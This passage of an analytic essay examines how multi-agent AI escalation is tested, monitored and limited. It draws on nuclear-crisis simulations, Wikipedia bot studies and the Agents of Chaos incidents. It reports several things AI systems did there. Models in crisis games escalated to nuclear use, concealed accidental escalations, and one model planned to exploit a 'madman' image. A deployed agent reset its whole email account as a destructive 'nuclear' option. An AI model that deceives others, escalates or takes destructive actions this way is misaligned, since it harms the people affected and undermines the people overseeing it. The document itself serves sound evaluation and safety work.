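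The score is an awkward measure because it also rises with the number of actions. In the scenario without an initial conflict, 2.8% of Llama-2-Chat's actions were violent or nuclear, compared with 2.2% of GPT-3.5's. But GPT-3.5 averaged a score of 20.9 and Llama-2-Chat averaged only 4.4, partly because GPT-3.5 took more than twice as many actions.

The score also doesn't record which earlier action each action responded to, so it doesn't distinguish nations that arm in response to each other from nations that would have armed anyway. Some of the nations had conflicting aims from the start. Rivera and colleagues released their data, so it may be possible to trace the responses and calculate how much escalation grows with each one. The models date from 2023, and the researchers describe the work as a proof of concept.

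### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers and moved simultaneously. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions, not the scores. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

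At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

However, the rules rewarded escalation and penalized conceding while the opponent advanced. The side that took the more escalatory action usually gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The lack of concessions is therefore weak evidence about how these models would behave where backing down benefits both sides, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

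The games are better evidence for the value of cross-play. In one scenario, a test of each leader's loyalty to its allies, the results depended heavily on the pairing:

| Pairing | Most severe action | Length in turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 (raises the possibility of nuclear use) | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 (nuclear attack on a military base) | 19 |
| Claude and Gemini | 850 (threat to destroy cities) | 16 |

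GPT-5.2 went no higher than 250 in this scenario, so the 575 was Claude's. A tester who had only run GPT-5.2 against itself would have seen 40 quiet turns and learned nothing about how it responds to a more aggressive partner. Each row is a single game, though, so the exact levels mean little.

GPT-5.2 also escalated further in games with a deadline, where the median of its most severe action per game was 900, compared with 175 in games without one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of which described a threat to the nation's survival. A tester can separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario by running the same scenario with and without a known last round.

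### Accidents and how opponents read them

Payne's games included execution errors. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the simulation had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The simulation disclosed the accident to that model but showed its opponent only the action.

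Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider disclosing an accident, but none told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Some planned to take advantage of the confusion. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and it planned to use this "madman" image to secure its gains.

Payne reports that opponents treated accidents as deliberate and calls this the fundamental attribution error, but gives only two quotations as evidence and no count of how often it happened. In one, Gemini concluded after an accident that Claude was willing to "shatter international norms", because Claude had gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns. Even at the highest accident rate, four or more accidents in five turns would happen only about 0.2% of the time. Gemini may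 have misread the latest escalation, but it was right that Claude had meant most of the escalations.

Always assuming intent would still have been a poor rule. By Payne's figures, about 105 of roughly 650 actions went well beyond what the model had announced. The recorded actions seem to include accidents, so up to 46 of those 105, or 44%, may have been unintended. A model with a reasonable understanding of its opponent would have seriously considered an accident, especially after a first surprise from an opponent that usually kept its word.

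A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make actions more severe, and that the paper's totals count the results as the models' own behaviour. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks were accidents in which GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 and 725, and the simulation raised both to 1,000. The criticism of the totals is fair. Both games ended immediately, so these two accidents provide no evidence about retaliation.

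A tester would need to compare an opponent's moves after an accident with its moves in a matching game without one to find out whether accidents start retaliation cycles. Payne reports no such comparison, but one result is still useful. If models don't disclose unprompted that an action was a mistake, a designer who wants agents to use this information should make the system that detects execution errors report them to both sides automatically.

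### How realistic the crisis games are

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models provide data on language models but little evidence of how people would behave in a crisis. They also find the models' escalation unsurprising. Models learn from the published literature on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve, and from public statements in which governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it.

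The first objection matters less to someone testing an agent, who wants data on the model. The second is a reason to doubt that the results carry over to other settings, because a model that escalates when cast as a Cold War leader may be drawing on texts unrelated to file storage or pricing.

The wording and language of a test can also affect its results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a study by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, changed the models' decisions. It also cites Touchent's finding that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's simulations were in English. With 21 games, we can't tell how much of the difference between the three models would remain if the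 wording or language changed, or if the games were simply run again.

Crisis games are therefore most useful for finding failures that designers hadn't thought of. Designers can't use them to estimate how often a deployed agent will escalate.

### When a monitor sees a conflict that isn't there

After release, a monitor has to find retaliation cycles in ordinary logs, where nobody planted the error. Wikipedia is an example of how this can go wrong. Its editors use programs called bots for repetitive work such as fixing links, and a bot sometimes reverts (undoes) another bot's edit. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova and colleagues treated these reverts as signs of disagreement and concluded that conflict arises even among benevolent bots. One of the researchers told the Oxford Internet Institute, in *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, that this was surprising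 because the bots all work towards the same goal.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing conflict and cooperation between automated software agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the study but also examined what the bots were doing. They used edit summaries to classify the reverts and interpreted them in the context of how Wikipedia works. They found that the overwhelming majority of the supposed conflicts were better described as routine and productive work.

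GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* explains that some routine processes require bots to revert each other. In its example, a bot adds a date to a "citation needed" tag, and a later edit deletes the whole paragraph, which undoes the bot's work but isn't a reply to the bot.

The original study defined conflict by a type of action, much as Grim defines defection, and had the same problem with actions that look hostile but do no harm. Suppose A uploads a new version of a file every night and B deletes the old one. A monitor that counts deletions would report this as conflict. Before reporting a retaliation cycle, a monitor should have evidence that each act was a response to the one before, and that the agents are worse off than they would be without the exchange.

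Real cycles are probably rare, so even an accurate monitor may raise mostly false alarms, just as an accurate defection detector mostly flags cooperators when defection is rare. A monitor that automatically suspends every pair it flags will therefore punish cooperators, so it should first collect more evidence.

### The case against prisoner's dilemma tests

Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that experiments with classic games can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The games are very simple, and language models have probably seen them in training. The models also react strongly to how a game is described, and may behave differently when they recognise a test. They may be poor at pursuing goals, so what looks like cooperation may be incompetence.

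Testers can reduce some of these problems by running each test with several descriptions and reporting how much the results vary. If changing a label affects the results more than the option to punish does, as it did with one of the models in Teo's study, the test provides little evidence about the effect of punishment. Testers can also replace the game with the agent's real task, in a copy of the real system. The agent is then less likely to repeat a memorised answer or recognise the test, because something like a missing receipt in an ordinary storage log doesn't look much like a test question.

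Weak goal pursuit is harder to rule out. A tester can first check that the agent understands its payoffs and chooses the better of two options when no other agent is involved. If it can't, its cooperation isn't evidence of anything. The concern about weak goals relies on a 2024 study, and GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour under deadlines, which suggests that some later models respond to what they stand to gain or lose. But this varies between models, so testers need to check it each time.

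Tilli's alternative is to measure specific properties of an agent and study how each one affects interactions. Several on her list bear on retaliation, such as how well an agent judges whether others are trustworthy, what it assumes about strangers, and how easily others can exploit it. Simulations would then test whether agents with known properties behave as predicted. This approach supports general conclusions better than a single cooperation score does, but it depends on having the right list of properties. A pair of agents can also fail in ways that neither agent shows alone, so testers have reason to use both approaches.

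A failed test is also more informative than a passed one. It shows that two agents can fall into a retaliation cycle after one planted error, whatever the underlying cause. Agents that pass may have recovered only because they recognised the game.

### Incidents with deployed agents

An agent retaliates when it harms another agent because of something that agent did. This becomes a cycle only if the target retaliates in turn and the first agent then retaliates again. Assessors most need to know whether the exchange continued and whether it escalated, and they can't learn either from an incident report that records only that an agent "retaliated".

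In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents in conditions close to real use. In February 2026, they gave six agents email accounts, persistent memory, a shared chat server and the ability to run commands, and invited 20 researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Two of the resulting incidents resemble parts of a retaliation cycle.

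In one, a researcher asked an agent owned by someone else to keep a password secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email account as a "nuclear" option. After the researcher approved twice, it did so and lost access to its mail. The response was far out of proportion to the problem, but it wasn't retaliation, because nobody had wronged the agent and the researcher had agreed to the reset.

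In the other, an agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept replying to messages it had already answered, because its instructions didn't tell it when to stop. The researchers eventually fixed this by limiting it to unread emails. This loop involved no punishment, but two agents with the same fault could keep a dispute going indefinitely, even if neither was designed to retaliate.

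Neither incident is a retaliation cycle. The crisis simulations and the Wikipedia studies don't document one between deployed LLM agents either, so they don't show how often such cycles happen in practice.

### Limits while the agents are running

No test covers every partner an agent will meet, so the designer also needs limits that work when testing has missed something. These limits should be enforced from outside the agent. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could edit their own operating instructions, so they could have changed or removed any limit written there.

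The earlier example of a cap showed that limiting the size of each reply can leave two agents stuck at the maximum. Limiting the total harm an agent may do to one partner avoids this. Suppose A may refuse no more than five of B's files per week, while B has no limit but never replies with more than 1.25 times the harm it suffered. The two can then refuse at most 11 files between them, compared with 19 in the invented log. Limiting only A is enough because B has no new refusals to answer once A stops.

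However, a real defector could wait until A has used up its allowance and then refuse everything. A should therefore alert a person when the allowance runs out, and that person can decide whether to end the arrangement.

A pause can do more damage than the conflict it interrupts. If A and B stop exchanging files altogether, they lose 20 points per night, more than they lost in the entire cycle in the log. It is usually better to pause only the punishment, with A storing all of B's files for two nights whatever B does. This ends the cycle if B is only retaliating, but if B refuses everything regardless, A gets 10 points less per night than if it refused too. A complete stop makes sense when the next reply could be irreversible, as when the agents have started deleting stored files. Either kind of pause has to last until all messages already sent have arrived, because a late refusal could restart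 the cycle.

Human review is slow, so it is best reserved for punishments that are severe or hard to undo. Agents that act once per second can exchange 600 moves in the ten minutes a reviewer might take to respond, so an automatic pause has to hold until the reviewer decides. If nobody responds, the safer default is not to carry out the punishment.

The limits should also determine when a person is called in, so that this doesn't depend on the agent asking. Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents couldn't reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owners. In the email incident, the agent did ask for confirmation before its most destructive action, but it asked the researcher who wanted the email gone, and the account's owner had no say. A request for review has to go to someone with authority over whatever the agent is about to damage, and it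 should include both agents' logs.
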